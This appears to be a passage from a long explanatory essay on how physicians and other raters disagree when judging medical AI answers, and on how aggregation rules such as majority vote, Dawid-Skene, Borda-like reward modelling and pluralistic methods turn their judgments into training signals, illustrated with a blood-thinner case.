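With enough judgments, statistics can recover part of what is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer to one conversation, graded against one of 34 criteria. Physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

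Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why the marks differed. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance, a measure of how much the marks differ, among its possible sources. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The physician's share is small, but it implies that a fairly lenient physician, one standard deviation above the average, marks "met" about 7 percentage points more often than a typical colleague. A one-standard-deviation difference between criteria changes that rate by about 17 points. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Calibrating strict raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement across HealthBench as a whole. It could still matter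 in a small test where one strict physician grades most of one product's answers.

Other likely causes also explained little of the disagreement. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, but the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No medical specialty had a clearly different rate of disagreement. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty seemed to disagree as often as those who didn't, although that test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

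A disagreement rate of 22.5% means that physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which sounds respectable. But they marked "met" 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. If every case had two raters who each said "met" at that rate, a rough calculation gives:

chance agreement = (0.77 × 0.77) + (0.23 × 0.23) = 0.646

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the quality of the answer, so the 81.8% they describe as noise in physicians' judgment also includes real differences between answers. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians can both give each answer the right mark, and the difference between those marks still counts toward the 81.8%. This kappa helps to estimate how much of the variance comes from such differences. For yes-or-no marks, kappa is roughly the share of variance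 that two raters have in common, here 36%. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that, which leaves about 21 points for differences between answers that both physicians noticed. On this estimate, disagreement about particular cases makes up about 61% of the variance, still far more than leniency and the criterion together.

### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The most useful clue came from labels that physicians had separately agreed on for some conversations. Each label indicated that the user's message was unclear or left out needed facts, that medicine had no settled answer, or that neither was true.

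| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. The odds were about 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when context was missing and about 0.15 when there was no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable association with disagreement, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25).

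This is good evidence that physicians disagree more often when they have to fill in missing facts, but it doesn't show that adding those facts would halve the disagreement. The tags explained only about 3% of the variation, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion physicians were applying. They may have been applying harder criteria to the conversations with missing context, such as whether the answer asked for the right details. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, in cases about seeking context.

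The result on medical ambiguity is also narrower than it sounds, because the HealthBench physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not what the patient should do. Two doctors who disagree about yearly mammograms can still agree that a reply presents the evidence as unsettled. If the physicians had instead had to recommend a screening schedule, genuine ambiguity might well have divided them.

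For the 72-year-old, the missing fact is whether she has bled before. A developer could add it to the test question, and the clinician who pictured a stomach bleed would probably change sides. But real users often leave out such details, and a test that always supplies them can't show whether the assistant would ask. It may be better to leave the question incomplete and change the criterion to give credit for asking about earlier bleeding. Reply A would then fail, and the clinicians would have less to disagree about.

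### Two raters and no second look

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians graded the answer. When the two disagree, nobody can tell which of them holds the unusual view. Two physicians picked at random will disagree 18% of the time if 90% of physicians would pass the answer, and will agree half the time if physicians are evenly divided.

Very different situations could produce the same 22.5% disagreement rate. About 13% of physicians might dissent on every case, which would look like occasional errors throughout the benchmark. Or physicians might be evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, in which case nearly half the benchmark would be contested. Having ten raters judge each case, even for only a few hundred cases, would help distinguish these possibilities.

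Borgohain and Mariathas borrow two terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). Pattern noise is a stable difference in how people respond to particular cases, such as one doctor's lasting worry about bleeds in older women. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgment from day to day. Only pattern noise could reflect a considered opinion or a value, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the ratings can't be used to separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might account for 20% to 40% of the leftover variance, but that is a guess based on research in which pathologists looked at the same slides twice.

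### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

In that research, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies between 2011 and 2014, using one slide per biopsy. They matched the diagnosis of a three-member expert panel 75.3% of the time. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancer. Before discussing the slides, the experts had agreed unanimously on only 75% of them. At least nine months after their first readings, 49 of the pathologists read their slides again.

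| Diagnosis | Agreement between different pathologists | Agreement between one pathologist's two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 89% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (a very early form) | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia | 43% | 53% |
| Benign, without atypia | 77% | 84% |

In one study, pathologists assessing atypia agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more often than with each other's. Most of the disagreement between two pathologists would apparently have arisen even if one of them had read the same slides twice. The task was harder than normal practice because the study included many borderline slides and allowed no second opinions. Still, a developer who sees two physicians disagree about an answer shouldn't assume that either would judge it the same way next month.

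Raw agreement is a poor way to compare such tasks. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists measured PD-L1, a protein whose level helps doctors decide who should get immunotherapy, in 199 lung cancers. Any two of them agreed 75% of the time, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians. Yet their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 because their verdicts were spread more evenly across the categories.

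Narrow questions also seem to produce more agreement. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports a test in which physicians checked only whether a clinical summary contained particular facts. A single physician's kappa with the majority verdict of seven physicians was 0.67. Some of the higher agreement than in HealthBench comes from comparing a physician with a majority, whose verdict is more stable than one colleague's.

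In *MedHELM*, a collection of 35 tests of medical AI, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians' scores on 31 clinic notes and 25 answers to medical questions. They first rescaled each clinician's scores so that strict and lenient raters had the same average. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect consistency, was still only 0.43. Differences in strictness can't explain the remaining disagreement, which fits Borgohain and Mariathas's finding that strictness accounted for a small share of disagreement.

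A jury of three language models agreed with the clinicians at 0.47, and Bedi and colleagues conclude that such a jury can stand in for clinician raters. The evidence for that is thin. With only 56 items, the confidence interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69. A simple program that measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer reached 0.44 without making any medical judgment. Clinicians also agree so loosely with each other that matching their level of agreement is an undemanding standard.

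### The case for settling disagreements

If most disagreement comes from oversights and vague definitions, a developer should resolve it before using the labels. The usual method is adjudication, in which experts review the disputed cases and settle on one answer. Some of the best evidence for adjudication comes from work on photographs of the retina. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 images for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image on which they differed until they all agreed.

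Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease identified by that final consensus. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%. Krause and colleagues also looked at why a separate group of three ophthalmologists had differed from the consensus. The most common causes were tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed (36%) and marks that weren't in the eye (20%), often caused by dust or flaws in the lens.

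The specialists also found gaps in the official definitions. They disagreed, for instance, about whether an image with many small haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of these disputes disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

When Krause and colleagues tested their model against majority votes, sharper images barely seemed to improve its detection of mild or worse disease. Measured against the consensus grades, its score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 with sharper images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Errors in the majority votes had apparently hidden the improvement.

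Judging the specialists' first answers by their own later consensus is somewhat circular, and no independent test confirmed who was right. But anyone can check whether a dark spot appears in the same place in every photograph from one camera, so the discussion probably corrected errors and didn't merely produce agreement.

Adjudication works less well when experts cannot point to such a spot. Schaekermann and colleagues asked 36 experts, in groups of three, to sort 30-second stretches of sleep recordings into stages such as dreaming sleep. Group members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches. The experts then took turns reviewing the disputed stretches alongside their colleagues' written reasons. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes remained.

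The cause of a dispute affected whether it could be settled. Experts who had scaled the signals differently on their screens disagreed more often at first, but this had no clear effect on whether they later agreed. Disputes were much more likely to last when the experts differed over whether a particular brain wave was present. The groups never met, and the system hid the experts' names, because discussion in an earlier in-person trial had favoured the most dominant members. A panel that reaches full agreement face to face may have settled some of its disputes in favour of its most dominant members.

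### The case for keeping every label

Other researchers would keep the disagreement in the data, because they think a single label leaves out information about the case that a model should learn and a test should reflect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends soft labels, which record the spread of opinion as probabilities. If seven of ten experts choose one diagnosis and three choose another, the label assigns 70% to the first and 30% to the second. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes ways to score a model directly against such probabilities.

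Disagreement between clinicians can change a model's score. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) describe how six dermatologists diagnosed a skin growth from a photograph. Several put haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, at or near the top of their lists, but five of the six also listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If the official answer is haemangioma, a model can get full credit without mentioning melanoma. When Stutz and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, a model whose three suggestions left out melanoma scored 70% on this image, while one that included it scored 100%.

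At least a quarter of the images in the collection had substantial uncertainty of this kind. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed images and attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive photographs or missing information, and only a few cases to mistakes. Their review was informal, but it is consistent with the HealthBench result on missing context. A dermatologist in a clinic could learn more by touching the growth or ordering a biopsy, but clinicians can't get that information by discussing the photograph.

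Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to adjudication more directly in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They argue that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the result is one more opinion, because a different third doctor might have decided the other way. If 60% of experts would choose the majority label, a new expert should match it about 60% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

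One test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared the majority labels with the judgments of a second group of three radiologists. The second group matched the majority label 95% of the time when the first five had all agreed, and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

Contested cases can also make a weak model look like an expert. One task was to spot medical devices, such as tubes, on X-rays. Where the five radiologists agreed, the human newcomers scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed findings with false alarms, and the AI models scored more than 0.2 lower. Where the radiologists split three to two, the humans scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. A single average would obscure the large gap on the clear cases. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which takes little work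 and is worth doing whichever side is right.

The argument for keeping every label is strongest against a lone tiebreaker who sees nothing new. It is weaker against the retina specialists, who looked again and found lesions they had missed. Keeping every label also preserves mistakes. If three of ten graders overlook a bulging vessel, a soft label of 70% reflects the graders' attention more than the condition of the eye. With two raters, as in most HealthBench cases, the only possible soft labels are 0%, 50% and 100%, which represent medical opinion only crudely.

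### Both approaches on the blood-thinner question

If the developer keeps the ten original marks for Reply A, expert opinion will appear evenly split. An assistant trained on them might tell the 72-year-old that half of doctors would advise against the drug. That would mislead her, because two of the five objections were not about the drug's merits and another concerned a stomach bleed she may never have had.

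Discussion would resolve those three. The clinician who misread the reply would correct the mark, and the strict one would learn that this criterion doesn't cover referrals. If the developer adds that the woman has never had a serious bleed, the third would probably change sides. Eight of the ten would then approve of Reply A.

If the panel had to reach full agreement, the last two clinicians might give in, and the record would lose the objections the woman most needs to hear. The reply should include the doubt about the trials. It could say that people like her were rare in the research and that her risk of bleeding is less certain than the figures make it look. The clinician who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke disagrees about values, so the reply should ask the woman how she compares the two.

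Recording an 80% to 20% split would be better than forcing agreement, but it isn't enough, because the percentages don't show how the two objections differ. Another trial could settle the first objection, but the second depends on which outcome the patient fears more. Even if nine of the ten clinicians feared bleeding more, she would still be entitled to fear a stroke more. The label should identify the decision as preference-sensitive and include the clinicians' reasons next to their marks.

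The developer should let clinicians discuss a case long enough to correct slips and misunderstandings, then keep any disagreement that remains. Doing this for all of the roughly 6,600 HealthBench cases on which physicians disagreed would be expensive, but it may not be necessary. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used consensus grades on only 3,737 to tune it.

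For the remaining cases, the rating form could ask for a one-line reason with every "not met". These reasons won't always be accurate. A clinician who dreads bleeding complications may sincerely write that the evidence for the drug is weak, and a colleague or patient may need to ask which trial they have in mind. The developer could also send a few hundred cases back to the same physicians some months later, which is close to what Borgohain and Mariathas recommend as the next step.

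## Combining many judgments into one training signal

After the ten clinicians have discussed Reply A, corrected their slips and written down their reasons, the developer still has to turn their ten marks into something a model can learn from. An aggregation rule combines many people's judgments into one label, score or ranking. Some rules are designed for raters who are all looking for the same right answer, and others for raters who want different things. Advice about a blood thinner involves both facts and values, so a rule that handles one well may mishandle the other.

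### When a majority is more likely to be right

The simplest rule is majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose three raters judge whether a medical claim is true, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

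If three raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 such raters, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. It is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and about 15% of the time with 25.

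Raters are right less than half the time when something misleads most of them in the same direction. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay raters called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, so they rejected only 13%. If three such raters voted independently, a majority vote would reject fewer than 5%.

Independence is also hard to get. Raters who never meet and vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same evidence, learned the same way of thinking or worked under the same distractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these common causes. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) shows that when jurors share evidence, their accuracy as a group levels off, as the jury grows, at the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

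Suppose the published evidence supports the right answer on 90% of questions, and each rater interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One rater is right on 74% of questions and a majority of three on about 82%, but adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 90%. Voting also lowers accuracy on the questions where the evidence misleads, from 20% for one rater to 10% for a majority of three. A larger panel of paediatricians in 2000 would probably have been just as wrong about peanuts.

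Condorcet's theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a blood thinner prevents six strokes per hundred people. The number of bleeds that would be as bad as a stroke differs from person to person, so a majority vote on it can only show which view is more common among the raters.

### Weighting raters by their mistakes

Majority vote counts a pharmacist and a guesser equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. The method alternates between two steps:

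1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and count how often each rater departs from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each possible answer is, then return to the first step until the numbers stop changing.

The second step uses this formula for one item:

P(true answer is k) = π_k × θ_1k × θ_2k × … / (the same product, added up over every possible answer)

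Here π_k is the share of items whose true answer is k, and θ_1k is the probability that rater 1 would give the rating they gave if the true answer were k. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true answer.

Suppose two lay raters say that a claim is true and a pharmacist says it is false. The lay raters accept 95% of true claims and 87% of false ones, roughly as in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, and half of all claims are true. Multiplying the starting probability by the probability of each rating gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.045, for "true" and 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.90, or 0.341, for "false". The claim therefore has an 88% probability of being false, although the majority accepted it. About 25 lay raters would all have to say "true" to cancel out the pharmacist's rating.

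Dawid and Skene's example used ratings from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist read all the forms three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of Dawid and Skene's model to the same ratings. It gave a nearly certain answer for 40 of the 45 patients. The anaesthetists seemed fairly accurate, and their mistakes were typically one point off.

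The method needs a lot of data. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the number of judgments required grows at least in proportion to the number of raters and to the square of the number of possible ratings. A yes-or-no mark involves two error rates per rater, while the nine-point RAND scale would involve 72. A few trusted labels help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes combining labels from two language models with this method, starting from 400 labels by people. A developer with two grader models could do the same, starting from a few hundred answers that clinicians had checked carefully.

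The method also assumes that a rater's error rates carry over from one item to the next, which is doubtful in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a long-standing finding that how well a doctor reasons about one case doesn't predict their performance on the next. In one study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the error variance was at the level of individual items. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that the Dawid–Skene method's errors become exponentially rare when its assumptions hold. They add that it can perform worse when the assumptions fail, whereas majority vote is more robust.

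The method fails worst when raters want different things. Suppose ten patients judge 100 medically acceptable replies about blood thinners, half of which recommend the drug and half of which advise against it. Seven patients fear strokes more and approve only of replies that recommend the drug, while three fear bleeds more and approve only of replies that advise against it. The method starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the seven are always right and the three are always wrong. It then counts the three patients' dislike of a reply as evidence that the reply is good.

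Pullin and colleagues' software starts with an assumed rater accuracy of about 60%, which reduces this effect but doesn't prevent it. If the majority's answers were taken as true, its default settings would give the three patients an estimated accuracy of about 8%.

The same problem can be hidden in real data. Pullin and colleagues also analysed five dentists who looked for cavities on X-rays. Four were better at recognising healthy teeth, and the fifth was better at recognising decay. The fifth may have been more skilled at spotting cavities, or may have preferred a false alarm to a missed cavity. The model represents both the same way, as a pattern of errors. A developer can't avoid the problem by declaring one rater correct, because, as Walter and Irwig warn, treating a senior clinician as free of error biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

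The Dawid–Skene method is a sensible way to decide whether a reply states the right dose, as long as many raters judge enough items, but a poor way to decide whether a patient should accept a risk.

### What a reward model does with mixed preferences

Raters' choices pooled to train a reward model act much like votes, but developers rarely choose the voting rule deliberately. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the data leave out something that influenced the raters, which they call hidden context. It might be who the rater was, what the rater feared, or whether the instructions asked about safety or helpfulness. They proved that the standard training method then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

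An answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula adjusts every answer's score until its predicted average share of wins matches its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in a tournament.

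The three replies to the 72-year-old show how this can go wrong. Suppose 55% of raters fear a stroke more than a bleed and rank the replies A, C, B. The other 45% fear a bleed more and rank them B, C, A. Reply A scores highest at 1.10, followed by C at 1.00 and B at 0.90.

Adding Reply B2, a clumsier paraphrase of Reply B that every rater ranks directly below B, changes the two rankings to A, C, B, B2 and B, B2, C, A.

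| Reply | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total without B2 | To B2 | Total with B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | – | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| B2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.90 |

Reply B now wins, although no rater has changed their mind and 55% still prefer A to B. B gained a full point because every rater prefers it to its bad copy.

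Reply A's fitted score is about 0.27 higher than Reply B's without B2, but about 0.26 lower with it. Training can magnify these small gaps. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of giving the better-scored reply by exp(β × gap), where β measures how strongly training favours higher-scored replies. If β is 10, a gap of 0.26 multiplies the odds by more than 13. A clumsy paraphrase could therefore change what the assistant tells thousands of people with atrial fibrillation.

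This example is simpler than real training. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each reply whatever score fits best. A real reward model would probably detect that B and B2 are almost the same text. But near-copies are common, because developers draw the candidate replies from a language model that tends to produce the same answer in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method isn't robust to near-copies.

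Halpern and colleagues propose giving less weight to replies that are similar to one another. The effect depends on how the developer measures similarity. Replies recommending 1 g and 10 g of paracetamol differ by one character, so a measure based on wording might count them as near-duplicates even though the second dose is dangerous.

The limits of a real reward model can also create errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every rater agrees about them. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons. If most comparisons depend on tone and few on dosage, a model might score an answer with the wrong dosage higher, even when the raters unanimously prefer the correct one.

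### Compromise, tactics and strong feelings

Borda counts have the advantage of rewarding answers that many people can accept. Suppose the raters who fear bleeding most want to be asked about their priorities, and so rank the replies C, B, A, while the 55% still rank them A, C, B. Reply C wins with a score of 1.45, against 1.10 for A. A strict majoritarian would object because a majority prefers A to C, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of result among the method's known failures. For the 72-year-old, though, C is probably the better reply. Critics complain that the same tendency favours bland answers, and a bland answer to someone with chest pain could be dangerous.

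The method also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the last example, the 55% could falsely rank C last, reporting A, B, C. Reply A would then win with 1.10, against 1.00 for B and 0.90 for C. Paid raters may not care enough to try this, but clinicians with strong views about a treatment, or a company that wants its drug recommended, might.

Because pooled choices don't record how strongly people feel, a majority with a mild preference can also outvote a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information. For example, if 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 20, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but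 80% of users would vote against it. Training could remove a medical assistant's warning about a rare drug interaction in the same way.

Better analysis of the same data can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone, even an unlimited number, can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. Collecting slightly more from each rater can help. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences, because both produce a 50% vote. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Developers should therefore at least record which choices came from the same rater, using an anonymous code.

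### Borrowing other voting rules

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use it to decide who gives feedback, what they are asked and how to combine the answers. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without being affected by how people rank a third, and prevent one person from dictating the result.

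Some rules still handle the example better. Many developers replace the split on each pair with its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Reply A beats B, C and B2, so it comes first whether or not B2 is included. But the rule counts a 51% majority as much as a 99% one, so a reply that 49% of patients would hate can look like a safe choice.

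Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and trains the assistant so that raters prefer its replies to those of any rival at least half the time. If one reply beats every other, the assistant always gives that one. But majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The assistant would then give each reply a third of the time.

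There is a mathematical case for Nash learning. Researchers measure a rule's "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the rule achieves. When raters' choices closely track how much they benefit, the distortion of ordinary reward learning is at least about twice that of Nash learning, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can improve on Nash learning by much. For medical advice, however, it would be strange to let chance decide which of two women with the same history is told to take a blood thinner. And when one reply does win outright, the 45% who wanted something else get nothing from the rule.

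### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, a method Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. A simple version predicts an average and a standard deviation, so the range is wider for answers that people disagree about. Training can then reward each answer according to a score near the bottom of its range, which steers the assistant away from answers that some raters would strongly reject.

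They tested the idea on a set of general chatbot comparisons. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data given to the reward models didn't show which half a comparison came from. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and how often its scores matched people's judgments about which ordinary answer was more helpful.

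| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the bottom of the range roughly halved the standard model's preference for harmful answers but reduced agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. The method also detected that something was missing from the data. In the simpler version, the text of the answers explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from one kind of choice, but only 53% when it learned from both. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant with them.

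For the blood-thinner question, suppose Reply A has an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while Reply C, which asks the woman what she fears, has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest 1% are more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which means below −2.5 for A and below −0.1 for C. Training on the average would favour A, while training on the lowest scores would favour C.

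But this kind of caution protects raters who object, whether or not their reasons are good. Raters may also disagree about a reply that correctly refuses antibiotics for a cold, and the method could then make the assistant less likely to refuse. A wide range of ratings is best treated like a RAND panel's "uncertain" verdict, as a sign that someone should look at the raters' reasons.

### Choosing a jury or serving several groups

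In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury, and the model predicts the jury's verdict. When online comment moderators designed their own juries, the choice of jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. For the 72-year-old, a developer might pick six people recently diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, three doctors, a pharmacist and two carers.

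This at least makes the choice of raters visible, whereas ordinary pooling leaves it to whoever signed up. The developer still has to justify choosing six patients rather than three. A jury also produces a single verdict, so if its members disagree because they fear different things, the same minority loses. The predictions are also only as good as the records behind them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that anyone who publishes such data should say who was sampled, which of their characteristics were kept, what was combined, how disagreement was recorded, and which answers people could choose from. The last item is easy to forget, but a jury could not have chosen a reply that asked the woman about her fears unless one was among the candidates.

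Pluralistic methods give up on a single verdict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes three kinds, and they suit medical advice to very different degrees:

| Kind | What the assistant does | On the blood-thinner question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the full range of reasonable responses | Explains the case for and against the drug |
| Steerable | Adapts to a perspective on request | Recommends what fits the woman's stated priorities |
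| Distributional | Varies its answers to match the spread of views in a population | Recommends the drug to 55% of people who ask and advises 45% against it |

The third might be useful for simulating a survey, but as advice to one person it is little better than a random pick. The first two work well in sequence, and Reply C is the first step.

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on health questions. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark for such questions, compares four approaches on eight language models. One approach instructs the model to be pluralistic. The most elaborate, ModPlural, has a main model draw on several smaller "community" models, each representing a perspective or culture. The main model then summarises their responses, picks one, or blends their predictions word by word, depending on which of the three kinds of pluralism the developer wants (*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*,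 2025).

None of those three steps checks whether a community model's response is medically true. If one response included the claim that a herbal tea prevents strokes, a faithful summary would include it as one view among several. Summarising a range of opinions is safe only after someone has decided which opinions are reasonable. Methods that learn each user's preferences also lack this check, and Halpern and colleagues warn that these methods can reinforce what a person already believes.

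### Safety first, then the patient's values

A two-stage rule keeps the two kinds of judgment separate. Clinicians first exclude the unsafe answers, and the patient's values then determine the choice among the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest something similar, saying that a developer would ideally train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them explicitly. They didn't test this approach, because it works only if the data show which question each rater was answering. A developer who writes the rating form can make sure this is recorded.

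Under this order, an unsafe reply gets the lowest score however good the rest of it is, whereas HealthBench's points let a reply's strengths offset unsafe content. Patients' preferences affect only the ranking of the safe replies.

We can add a Reply D to the invented figures for the 72-year-old. It recommends the blood thinner and says she can keep taking ibuprofen every day for her knees, which we assume raises the number of serious bleeds from 7 to 12 per hundred people. To compare the options, we count each stroke as 1 and each bleed as the number of strokes she would consider equally bad. Lower totals are better.

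| Option | Strokes per 100 | Bleeds per 100 | Total if a bleed is as bad as a stroke | Total if a bleed is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug (Reply A) | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| No drug (Reply B) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Drug and daily ibuprofen (Reply D) | 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

In the first stage, clinicians exclude Reply D and send back any version of A or B that hides one of the risks. In the second stage, the assistant finds out how the woman weighs a bleed against a stroke, as Reply C does, and supports whichever remaining option has the lower total for her. The 45% who fear bleeding more are no longer outvoted by the 55% who don't, because each patient's answer depends on her own view of the risks.

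The second stage works only if the assistant acts on what the patient says. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a test in which four language models advised on a cancer case and a heart case after the patient had stated a preference. All four acknowledged the preference every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Between 62.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 100% (DeepSeek-R1) of the shifts went in the direction the patient's values implied. The test covered only two cases, newer models may do better, and a small shift is sometimes the right one. Still, a rater who passed replies for acknowledging the patient's values would have passed all of them.

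A developer can use the invented figures for a stricter test. Under those figures, the drug is the better choice only if a woman considers a bleed less than 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. An assistant should therefore recommend it to a woman who puts the ratio at 1.2 but not to one who puts it at 2. The developer can change only that number in the question and check whether the advice changes.

The rule is weakest at its first stage, where somebody has to set the safety limit. Clinicians would rule out the drug if they excluded any option that causes more than 5 serious bleeds per hundred people, and they would rule out going without it if they excluded any option that allows more than 8 strokes. Either limit seems medically prudent, but it would leave only one option, so the woman's values could not affect the choice.

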